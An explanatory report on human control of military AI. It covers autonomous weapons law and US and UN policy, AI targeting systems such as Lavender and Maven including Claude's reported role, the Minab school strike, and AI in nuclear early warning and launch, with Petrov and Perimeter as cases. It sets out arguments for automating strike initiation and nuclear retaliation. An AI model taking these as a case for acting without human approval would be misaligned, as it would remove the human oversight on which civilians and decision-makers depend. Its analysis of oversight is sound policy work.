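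In Just Security's swarm example, a brigade sends drones after a tank formation that aircraft spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The commander selected a formation that no longer exists, and it is unclear whether the drones may now hunt single tanks that seem to have belonged to it. It is also unclear whether she is responsible if they do so and break the law of war. The rule about asking for further instructions helps only if the radio works. The directive doesn't specify how long a selection lasts, but the safest interpretation is that hers lapses once the drones cannot tell the tanks she chose from any others.

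### Distinction, proportionality and precaution

The people who use a weapon must obey international humanitarian law, whatever category the weapon falls into. The main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a supplement to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified it but accepts its basic principles as binding customary law.

The duty of distinction allows soldiers to attack only combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. Software can help identify these targets, but someone has to decide how much certainty an attack requires. Suppose a drone fires whenever it rates a vehicle as at least 90% likely to be military, and its ratings are accurate. Of the vehicles it rates at exactly 90%, one in ten will be civilian. Whoever sets the threshold accepts the resulting civilian deaths in advance. Raising it would spare more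 civilians but let more shipments of shells through.

Before launch, the commander could also try to weigh civilian harm against military advantage, as proportionality requires. She might decide that destroying one load of shells can justify endangering one bystander but not two, and program the drone to hold its fire if it sees more than one. But the value of the shells can change during the night. If her artillery destroys the enemy's guns at midnight, the shells are worth much less at two in the morning, but the drone will still apply the rule from ten o'clock.

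The principle of precaution requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and avoid harming civilians. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. If a school bus pulls up beside a lorry that an autonomous weapon is about to strike, nobody is watching to notice that the harm would now be excessive. Defenders of autonomous weapons can reply that a gunner cannot call back a shell either, and that the law requires only what is feasible. That is a good answer if the enemy is jamming every radio link, but a poor one if the army could have kept a link and chose not to so that it could use fewer operators.

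The United States and many supporters of a treaty disagree about whether these duties require a human decision for each attack. The American position, set out in the US military's law of war manual, is that the duties bind people, not weapons. The commander must therefore not use the drone unless she can expect the result to be lawful. Many supporters of a treaty agree that the duties bind people, but conclude that a person must be able to make the judgement for every attack.

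Much of this disagreement is about how long an "attack" lasts. Protocol I defines attacks only as acts of violence against the adversary. If the drone carries four missiles and destroys four lorries over six hours, the commander may call this one attack, which she judged before launch, while a critic may count four and say that nobody judged any of them. State practice gives the commander some support. When Britain, Germany and several other countries ratified the protocol, they declared that they would assess the military advantage of an attack as a whole, not of its separate parts. But the protocol also forbids bombardment that treats several clearly separate military targets in a town as one, which limits how much a commander can count as a single attack.

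The three duties therefore seem to require a person to judge each attack, but not to approve each shot. Her judgement can cover several shots if she knows roughly what the weapon will encounter. She may know this when the weapon operates for twenty minutes over an enemy airfield, but is far less likely to when it operates for six hours over a public road. An order to destroy military vehicles anywhere in a province for a week would leave her with almost nothing specific to judge.

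### American policy in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the Pentagon to issue an updated Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. By early December the Pentagon had published no new version, and the January 2023 text was still the public rule. Officials may have changed their practice without announcing it, since the memorandum also called for a classified annex on sensitive matters.

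NSPM-11 directs national security agencies to adopt AI faster and remove "unnecessary barriers" to deploying it, and it restricts AI vendors' ability to disable or alter systems the military depends on. It requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. A system with a person on the loop could meet that definition without anyone approving its actions. The memorandum's only mention of human oversight is a complaint that America's competitors have little regard for it.

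Just Security recommended a modest update in which the Pentagon would explain how narrowly it defines a specific target group and where AI agents that plan and carry out multi-step operations fit into its categories. Weapons and programs that share data may together select a target even though none would count as autonomous alone. As of July 2026, Just Security knew of no reports that the United States had authorised an offensive weapon to work fully autonomously, but the Pentagon had not ruled it out.

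Congress has meanwhile tried to write rules of its own. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the yearly defence bill on 10 June. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the draft largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. It would also write the existing senior review into law and keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", with a list of what weapons must have:

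- supervision by human operators
- a way to intervene or end an engagement
- fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control
- enough monitoring data for the people in control
- records of the data and logic behind each selection of a target
- compliance with international law, the rules of engagement and Pentagon policy

Most of this text follows a bill by the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons. According to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026), it also includes parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly, who wanted humans to keep authority over lethal force. The draft separately forbids using autonomy or AI to decide on a nuclear launch and would set up a database of failures and near misses.

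None of these requirements puts a person in the loop. But if weapons really had to work under supervision and with a way to intervene, it would be difficult to deploy a drone with no link to an operator, which the 2023 directive permits after review. The rule on records could matter just as much, because the commander might then be able to tell the farmer's family why the software selected him as a target.

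The House bill would require the Pentagon to revise its own directive, under a section that the House Armed Services Committee lists as an update of policy on autonomous and AI-enabled systems. The Pentagon would have to consider many of the points in the Senate draft, but Liang finds the House version less specific and more deferential. The House passed its bill on 22 July. In the Senate, a motion to begin debate won 50 votes to 46 on 14 July, short of the 60 it needed, according to the voting record for the U.S. Senate's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026).

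On 8 December the committee's Republican chairman and senior Democrat released a negotiated text that draws on both bills (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026). The *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), the compromise text, includes sections on autonomous defences against small drones and on how autonomous uncrewed ships must be. The six requirements above come from the Senate committee's June draft, and negotiators often soften or drop such provisions before a final vote.

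Rules also need staff to apply them. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on the Pentagon's guidelines for AI. It found that the office overseeing AI was 70% understaffed and nearly half of the plan for responsible AI was unfinished, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026). The main coordinating council had not met for months. Directive 3000.09 requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the Pentagon's strategy for responsible AI, which appears to be the same plan, so reviewers may be checking weapons against unfinished guidance. The Senate draft would give more duties to the office that tests whether weapons work in realistic conditions, but Liang adds that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

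The Pentagon is also creating an organisation to use these weapons. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's drone operations together (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Two months later, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Senate draft provides for a similar command responsible for joint training and doctrine. If the new command takes on those tasks, its manuals may do more than the directive to define "appropriate" judgement, because operators learn in training whether to question the software's choice of target.

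### The Geneva talks

International talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and booby traps. Its members took up the subject in 2013 and later gave it to a group of government experts. The group decides by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. In 2023 the United Nations set a goal of concluding a binding treaty by 2026.

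The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict and has an official role under the Geneva Conventions, made the best-known proposal in 2021. It would prohibit two kinds of autonomous weapon. One is any weapon whose effects its users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, because they could not then tell whether an attack would be lawful. The other is any autonomous weapon that people design or use to apply force against human beings. The ICRC would allow the rest only within limits:

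- The targets should be things that are military by nature, such as radars and missiles.
- The weapon should operate for a limited time, in a limited area and on a limited scale, so that a person can judge the specific attack.
- Armies should use it only in places without civilians or civilian objects.
- People must be able to supervise it, intervene in time and switch it off.

A ship's missile defence would pass this test in the open sea. The drone above the road attacks vehicles, so the ban on autonomous weapons against people might not apply to it, even though it kills the drivers. But the third limit would rule it out, because farmers use the road. Whether the Harpy would pass depends on where the enemy had put the radar, because a transmitter in the desert and one on a hospital roof emit similar signals.

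The ICRC's ban on attacking people goes further than the three legal duties. A machine that could reliably tell a soldier from a civilian might comply with distinction, but the ICRC would still prohibit it from killing the soldier. One reason is the dignity argument. A more practical reason is that a soldier's legal status can change more easily than a tank's. A soldier who has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight becomes unlawful to attack, and recognising this takes some understanding of human behaviour.

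Negotiators in Geneva work from a "rolling text", a single draft that the chair revises as the talks go on. Like the approach above, it would ban weapons that nobody could use lawfully and regulate the others. The 2025 version called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". "Context-appropriate" leaves room for the American view that the right level varies, while "control" comes from the other side of the debate. With the drone that both sides have in mind, a commander might exercise judgement by studying the road before the launch. Control suggests that she can also affect what happens, either by stopping the drone or by having limited beforehand where, for how long and against what it may fight.

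The United States and Russia opposed international rules, so by September 2026 diplomats doubted that the group would agree (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, Reuters). At a Review Conference in Geneva in November, the convention's members extended the work to 2028 and left open whether its result would be legally binding.

### The dispute over a treaty

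More than 120 states have said they want a binding treaty. Austria, Mexico, Brazil and Costa Rica are among the most active, and the ICRC and the UN Secretary-General support them. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly voted to hold further consultations on autonomous weapons, with 166 states in favour and only Belarus, North Korea and Russia against.

These states argue that the existing law was written for people who choose their targets but does not explicitly require a person to choose them, so each government can interpret it to fit the weapons it is building. They also worry that the weapons will spread, because drones are cheap and software that works for one army can reach an armed group or a police force that holds no legal reviews. They would like to act before armies depend on such weapons. In 1995, the same convention banned lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, before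 any army had used them in war. That precedent is encouraging but limited, since blinding lasers had a narrow use and few generals regretted losing them.

The United States and Russia argue that humanitarian law already applies to every weapon. An attack that fails to distinguish soldiers from civilians is a crime whether a person or a program chose the target. The United States has preferred voluntary commitments, such as a political declaration on military AI it launched in 2023. It also says autonomy can protect civilians by making attacks more accurate. Russia says each state should decide how to keep control of its own weapons. India has also opposed a binding treaty for now.

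The argument that existing law is sufficient is strong against the part of the rolling text that would ban weapons nobody could use lawfully, because such a ban adds little. It is weaker against the ICRC's proposals, which would forbid some attacks that the law now seems to permit, such as an accurate autonomous strike on a soldier. Opponents of those proposals also have to argue that such attacks should stay legal.

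A ban can also be too narrow to matter. China has said it could support one, but in a 2018 paper it counted weapons as autonomous only if, among other things, nobody can stop them once they have started and they can learn to exceed human expectations. An army could avoid a ban based on that definition by giving its weapons a way to be shut down.

The most serious practical objection is that compliance would be hard to check. Inspectors can count missiles, but they cannot see from outside whether a drone needs its operator's approval before it attacks, and an army could remove that requirement with a software update the night before a battle. Supporters answer that a treaty could require records of each target selection, like those in the Senate draft, which investigators could examine after a suspicious attack. That might work between states that let investigators in, but it would do little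 in a war like the one in Ukraine, where jamming gives an advantage to whichever side lets its drones finish an attack without an operator, and neither side would hand over its software.

If the talks fail in 2028, supporters could negotiate elsewhere, without the consensus rule. States did this for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. The mine treaty still influenced countries outside it. Production and trade fell sharply, and the United States restricted its own use for years. But this influence is weakest where a government expects to be invaded. In 2025 Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania decided to leave the mine treaty because of the threat from Russia.

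## AI that recommends targets to people

Much military AI sorts intelligence and proposes targets, and an officer decides on every strike. Directive 3000.09 appears to exempt such software, and a treaty against autonomous weapons would probably not cover it either. But if the officer can't check the targets she approves, the software has in effect chosen them, and she can check less as the list of targets grows.

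### From sensor data to approval

Suppose the army feeds its drone footage into software that builds a target list. The farmer parks his lorry in a barn. The software has filmed the lorry behind two convoys, so it proposes the barn as an ammunition store. Real systems differ, but the steps are roughly these:

| Step | What the software does | What the approving officer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting | Takes in drone film, satellite images, intercepted calls and old intelligence files | Usually none of this |
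| Detecting | Marks the lorry and the barn | Two symbols on a map |
| Combining | Links the barn to the convoys, and to an eight-year-old file that lists it as an army depot | The label "ammunition store", perhaps with a list of sources |
| Ranking | Puts the barn 14th out of 120 targets | Its rank, but not how the software calculated it |
| Matching | Proposes a weapon and a time | The proposal, perhaps with an estimate of civilian harm |
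| Approving | Records her answer | A summary, with a choice of yes or no |

By the last step, nearly everything the officer knows about the barn is a conclusion the software has drawn. Some of those conclusions may depend on each other. The lorry looked military partly because it stopped at a listed depot, and the old listing looked current because a military lorry stopped there. If her screen shows these as two sources, she may think they confirm each other. She most needs to know how old the file is, but a designer might leave that out to keep the screen simple. To get information that does not come from the software, she would have to ask for a new photograph and wait for it.

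### Time per target

Whether she can afford to wait depends on a simple formula:

time per target = (reviewers × minutes available) ÷ targets

If four reviewers must check 120 targets in an hour, each target gets two minutes of one reviewer's time, enough to read a summary and look at a picture. To properly check a barn listed as a depot, a reviewer would have to find out when anyone last confirmed that it was a depot, compare old images with new ones, learn who lives nearby, and estimate how far the blast would reach. If that takes half an hour, four reviewers can check eight targets an hour, and checking 120 in an hour would take 60 reviewers.

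Reviewers may sensibly spend less than the average time on easy targets and more on doubtful ones. If 110 of the targets are tanks in open country that take thirty seconds each, the four reviewers have about eighteen minutes for each of the other ten. This works only if they can quickly tell which ten are doubtful, and a target with an old file does not look doubtful when its label shows high confidence.

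### Lavender and the Gospel

The most detailed allegations of hurried approval concern Israel's war in Gaza. In November 2023, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine on the Gospel, a system that recommends buildings to bomb. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, had said it produced 100 targets a day in Gaza, where the army had previously produced about 50 a year. In April 2024, Abraham reported on Lavender, which recommends people as targets. Members of the US Congress later put that article in the record of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*.

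Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war told Abraham that Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, and at its peak marked about 37,000 people as suspects. After staff checked several hundred of its suggestions by hand and found about 90% correct, the army let officers rely on it. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man, since Hamas's armed wing had no women.

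If the 10% error rate held for the whole list of 37,000 people, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 of them. One officer could check the list in about 206 hours at 20 seconds per person, compared with 18,500 hours at half an hour per person. The officer's check would catch a woman whom Lavender had marked, but it would miss two mistakes that the officers described, in which Lavender marked a man who shared a militant's name or a policeman whose pattern of phone use resembled a militant's.

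The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is a terrorist. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said that analysts must independently verify each target and that officers assess the expected civilian harm of each strike.

Testimony from six officers with first-hand experience is good evidence that some approvals were hurried, but it cannot establish how many. The error rate is also uncertain, because it depends on how the staff decided that a suggestion was correct and on the score at which Lavender marked someone, which the officers said changed during the war. The two accounts are partly compatible, because an army can call a score one input among several while its officers treat it as the answer, as the police in Durham often did with HART. People also made some of the most important decisions.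 According to the officers, commanders rather than software set the number of civilians a strike could be expected to kill, allowing up to 15 or 20 for one junior militant.

### Maven in the war with Iran

American officials have said much more in public about their own system. Project Maven began in 2017 as an attempt to find objects in drone video, which analysts had been watching for sixteen hours a day. The current Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, combines many kinds of data on a digital map. By March 2026, every regional military command was using it, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

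The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials said Maven identified the most important targets and helped choose weapons for them. American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (Bloomberg, 2026).

In May the Pentagon's chief AI officer told a House subcommittee that Maven and a related data platform had helped forces strike "upwards of 13,000 targets" and had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". But Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, also says that synchronising targeting now takes hours instead of weeks. The two figures presumably measure different parts of the work, and neither shows how long an officer spent on an approval. Global Security Review's *Why the "First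 AI War" is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) disputes the idea that officers approve strikes in seconds. Admiral Brad Cooper, who ran the campaign as head of US Central Command, promised that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", in a video statement that Newswav reproduced.

The number of strikes alone can't show that people approved targets without properly reviewing them. Spending half an hour on each of 1,000 targets in 24 hours would take about 21 reviewers on duty at all times, and the American military has far more analysts than that. Planners had also prepared many targets before the war.

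Maven also included Claude, Anthropic's language model. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. According to The New York Times (2026), Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. These accounts may differ partly over when a point of interest becomes a target. In an interview that Amnesty International USA cites, Anthropic's chief executive said he did not know whether or how the military had used the company's software to select targets in Iran.

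### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a Tomahawk missile hit a girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A letter from Democratic senators (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026) gives the reported toll as at least 175 people, about 120 of them children. Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults.

The school building had once belonged to the naval base next door. Satellite images examined by The New York Times show that a fence separated the two by 2016, and that the school later had its own entrances and a sports field painted on the asphalt. The Defense Intelligence Agency's data still labelled the building a military target. Officers at Central Command used that data to set the missile's coordinates, according to the preliminary findings of a military investigation. Officers should check old data against newer imagery, but the investigators did not yet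 know why nobody had. Sources who spoke to the Washington Post disagreed about what the planners thought the building was. One said a factory, and another mentioned an arms depot in the same area (carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

An analyst noticed the school and recorded the changes in 2019, but used a tool that had no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times investigation. That database dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on people entering data by hand. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards without updating its entry.

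The Pentagon's target-development software also repeatedly alerted officers to re-verify outdated intelligence, according to CNN's sources, cited in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports that senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" because they were in a hurry to supply targets for the start of the war. If that is right, the commanders had the authority to refuse and a clear reason to check. They were short of time, but the United States had considerable control over when the war began.

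### What is known about AI's part

The investigators considered whether AI or other data-processing software had caused the mistake. Officials told The New York Times that this was unlikely and that the probable cause was a common kind of human error. In 1999, before such software existed, the CIA made a similar mistake when it used outdated maps and took the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for a Yugoslav arms agency. The resulting air strike killed three people.

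This is the best public evidence on AI's role, but it comes from unnamed officials describing preliminary findings in March. It is still unclear whether Maven ranked the school as a target, whether Claude processed anything about it, and what the officer who approved the strike saw on the screen. The investigating general gave a report in April to Central Command, which did not release it. By early July, nobody had ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. A US official told CNN that the independent investigation was meant to replace that review. In October, Hegseth's advisers told staff that the report would not be released until after the midterm elections at the earliest, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised in Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026).

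AI could have contributed without making the original mistake. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that such systems amplify existing failures by changing the conditions in which officers exercise judgement. Suppose one database entry in 500 is a former military site where civilians now live or work. A campaign against 100 targets would probably hit none of these sites, but a campaign against 13,000 would hit about 26 unless somebody caught the errors. If software lets an army strike more places before anyone has rechecked them, it increases the number of civilian deaths from outdated entries, even when all its own outputs are correct.

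That account of the risk is plausible, but it explains Minab less well. The school stood beside a base of the Revolutionary Guards' navy, which was a top priority for the American campaign. Planners working more slowly from the same old file might well have put it on the first day's target list too.

### Whether the tools spare civilians

Supporters of these tools can use the same strike to argue for more software. A program that connected the 2019 note to the target database might have saved the school. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times they hoped automatic comparisons with public services such as Google Maps would flag anomalies for a person to examine. Software also doesn't get tired after hours of reviewing drone footage. In another paper for the 2018 Geneva talks, the United States argued that automated analysis could make commanders more aware of civilians near a target.

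The time-per-target formula partly supports them. Suppose that 20 of the 30 minutes needed to check a target are spent finding files and images, and that software can do this almost instantly. Four reviewers could then check 24 targets an hour properly, instead of eight. If the army still attacked only eight an hour, they could spend the extra time on doubtful targets, but if it raised its list to 120 an hour, they would be back to two minutes each. Stanley's statement gives the number of strikes and the gain in speed but does not mention civilian casualties, so it is no evidence that the Pentagon used the time saved to protect civilians.

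Better warnings also need people who will act on them. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He described targeting as a neglected career and said that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to fill targeting jobs. Amnesty International USA says the Pentagon had slashed its programmes for reducing civilian harm in the year before the war.

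Witnesses told members of Congress in Washington on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, which appears to have held the hearing, called witnesses from Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, among others. The critics' main concern was that AI can propose targets faster than people can verify them.

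Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) adds that armies are introducing AI into decisions about how to weigh expected civilian harm. If the software rates the barn's military value as "high" and expected civilian deaths as "low", it has already done part of the weighing that the law leaves to the commander. Giving her more time would help only if she could see where the ratings came from.

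The critics' case is strongest against approvals like the one the Israeli officer described, but approval need not be meaningless. The law students in the Los Angeles court trial caught most of their AI assistant's mistakes, though they had up to ten minutes per case and could see the passages it relied on.

### The revised doctrine and proposed rules

Hegseth has said publicly that AI does not make lethal targeting decisions. Schogol (2026) reports in *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* that commanders likewise describe AI as a way to speed up, but not control, the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it.

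In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised targeting doctrine that could give AI a larger role in designating targets. Bloomberg reported on it in June from internal documents, and *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) summarises the findings. Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026) gives a fuller account, but Sputnik is Russian state media and has reasons to make American policy look reckless. According to Sputnik, humans initiate actions under the current rules, but the doctrine describes a possible move to systems in which AI initiates them under human control. It also raises the possibility that faster wars will require fully autonomous systems. A spokesperson for the Joint Staff said the changes followed years of study.

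Hegseth's statement and the doctrine can both be accurate, since he was describing present practice and the doctrine also covers what may come later. If AI initiated strikes and people could only stop them, the officer would move from in the loop to on the loop. Suppose again that four reviewers face 120 targets in an hour and each check takes eight minutes, so they can check only 30. The other 90 targets wait if the reviewers are in the loop, but if they are on the loop, the army strikes those 90 without any check.

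Congress has considered regulating AI recommendations as well as weapons. The House defence bill would have the Pentagon write rules for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force, including target development. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, calls this a "big change". He points out that the different experts on a traditional planning team check one another, whereas it is almost impossible to see how an AI system reached its plan. The Senate's draft would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* observes that the draft again leaves this phrase undefined.

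A separate, more specific House bill would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a source that is not AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). That would help the farmer if commanders had someone photograph his barn again. But the outdated entry for the Minab school came from a database that people had filled in by hand, so the rule would also have to specify how recent the other source must be.

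## Nuclear launch

The United States, Russia and China cannot agree on rules for autonomous weapons, but all three say that people must control nuclear weapons. So do Britain and France, the other two nuclear powers that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises. India and Pakistan have issued similar statements, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*.

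One reason for this agreement is that a nuclear launch can kill millions of people, and nobody can call a ballistic missile back. Waiting for a person to decide is usually less dangerous than it is on a ship under attack, because a country with missile submarines at sea can still retaliate hours later. Nobody can measure how reliably software would recognise a real nuclear missile attack, because there has never been one. Governments also have selfish reasons, since none of them wants a fault in a rival's software to start a war, and few leaders want to give up so much power.

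### The order and the steps before it

If someone fired missiles at the United States, satellites would detect the heat of the rocket engines, and radars would detect the missiles some minutes later. Officers would judge whether the warning was real. Commanders would brief the president on options prepared long before, and the president alone would choose. Launch crews would check that the order was authentic, then carry it out.

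The president decides whether to launch, but software can shape every earlier step. Early-warning systems already partly automate missile detection and tracking, and AI could improve how they process, verify and present information, as Agahi (2026) explains in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*. If the software rated a warning as 97% likely to be an attack and listed three responses, the president would still decide, but might have little other information to use.

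That percentage would depend partly on a guess. Imagine a warning system that never misses an attack and gives one false alarm every ten years. If the chance of an attack is one in a thousand per year, only about 1% of its alarms will be real. But in a week of crisis when the chance of an attack is 1%, an alarm is about 84% likely to be real. Nobody can calculate that 1% from past attacks, so somebody has to estimate it from what the rival government seems to want.

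### Stanislav Petrov

Keating (2026) observes in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that people who ask for a human in the loop presumably have someone like Stanislav Petrov in mind. Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty just after midnight on 26 September 1983 in a bunker south of Moscow that received data from early-warning satellites. Relations with the United States were very bad. Three weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board.

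A siren sounded, and the computer reported that the United States had launched a missile. It gave the warning its highest reliability rating. Petrov's staff checked the system and found no fault. The computer then reported four more launches. Petrov telephoned his superiors and told them it was a false alarm, although he could not prove it. He then had to wait several minutes for ground radar, which detected nothing. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket engines.

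Petrov later explained that he expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, not five, and that he did not fully trust the satellite system because it was new. He still put the odds that the attack was real at about even.

Petrov's case shows that a person can reject a machine's high-confidence alarm when he has information that the machine did not use. Petrov was an engineer who knew the system's weaknesses, and he had radar as a second source of information. He was also willing to contradict the computer in an organisation that did not reward doing so. His superiors praised him at first, then reprimanded him for failing to keep his log during the alarm.

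But Petrov was assessing a warning, not deciding whether to launch, and the generals and political leaders above him might also have waited for radar confirmation. One correct judgement does not show that officers are good at spotting false alarms. Every warning of a nuclear missile attack so far has been false, so an officer who rejected all of them without thinking would have a perfect record. Petrov believed that colleagues with purely military training might have passed the warning on.

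Software could also have followed Petrov's reasoning, using a rule that five missiles without radar confirmation do not count as an attack. Nobody had written that rule, and Petrov was valuable because he noticed a case the designers had missed. A modern AI system might notice it too, but its developers would have few real alarms to test the system on.

### Perimeter

While Petrov was on duty, Soviet engineers were developing a system that would allow retaliation even if an American strike had killed the country's leaders. Perimeter, which Americans often call the Dead Hand, entered service in 1985. Accounts of it differ, but most describe these steps:

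1. In a crisis, the leadership switches the system on.
2. Sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as flashes, shock waves and radiation.
3. If they find them and the links to the General Staff have gone dead, authority to retaliate passes to a few officers in a deep bunker.
4. If those officers go ahead, they launch command rockets, which fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles.

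Perimeter's designers reportedly considered a version with no people in the last step, but the leadership rejected it. The officers in the bunker would be in the loop, but in a much worse position than Petrov. They would have no superior to telephone, and the system would already have indicated that their country was under nuclear attack. The leaders would also have made much of the decision for them by switching Perimeter on.

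Perimeter could also have protected human judgement earlier in a crisis, by giving leaders time to check whether a warning was false. Leaders who fear that a first strike will destroy their country's missiles or kill everyone who can order their use have a strong reason to launch as soon as a warning arrives. That reason is weaker if they know that retaliation will follow anyway. This argument is reasonable, since sensors are less likely to falsely detect several nuclear explosions than to register sunlight as a rocket. But it depends on nobody switching the system on by mistake, and on the sensors working in conditions that nobody can fully test.

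One argument for taking people out of the last step is that it could strengthen deterrence. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective, and their earlier experiments suggested that automated threats may be more credible because they reduce human control. An enemy may doubt that officers whose country is already in ruins would kill millions more people when it could save nobody, but an automated system would launch without such reluctance. However, an automated threat deters only an enemy who knows about it, and the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret. If deterrence failed, or if the alarm was false, the possibility that officers would refuse to launch would be the system's most valuable feature.

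### What governments have promised

The commitments differ mainly in how many of the steps before a launch they cover.

| Statement | Its scope |
|---|---|
| British defence AI strategy, June 2022 | "Human political control" of Britain's nuclear weapons at all times |
| American, British and French paper for an NPT conference, August 2022 | Human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
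| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | Human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| Section 1638 of the American defence act for 2025 | AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in executing the president's decisions |
| American report for an NPT conference, May 2026 | A human in the loop for "informing and executing" the president's decisions |
| Senate committee's draft defence bill for 2027 | No AI for a decision to initiate a nuclear launch or detonation |
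| Gillibrand's bill, June 2026 | No AI for selecting nuclear targets, or for executing a launch or detonation |

The word "informing" extends a promise of human involvement to people in Petrov's position. Without it, a government could let software assess a warning alone and still keep the promise if a leader gave the order. But even the broader wording allows AI in the assessment, since an officer who reads the software's summary and passes it on is arguably involved.

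At a summit in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 of 100 countries endorsed a text calling for human control over actions critical to "informing" decisions about nuclear use, as well as executing them. China did not endorse it, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment*. Two months later in Lima, presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the narrower principle that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time China had made such a statement, according to NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that neither country had been about to hand control of its weapons to AI, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). The statement therefore probably changed no plans, though it gave later negotiators something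 to build on. They have made little use of it, and the Arms Control Association knows of no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to put the principle into practice.

US law also covers less than the US has promised. In July 2024 Senator Edward Markey proposed making it US policy to keep a human in the loop for "informing and executing" nuclear decisions (Congressional Record, 2024). Congress instead passed Section 1638, a statement of policy with no penalty attached (AGORA, *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*). The section lists stronger early-warning networks among the opportunities that AI offers. Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the section, confirms in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that it allows AI in early warning.

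The Senate committee's draft defence bill would go further by prohibiting the use of AI for a launch decision instead of declaring a policy. Liang calls the ban categorical. The Coons–Reed bill behind the draft, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, had allowed exceptions in other statutes.

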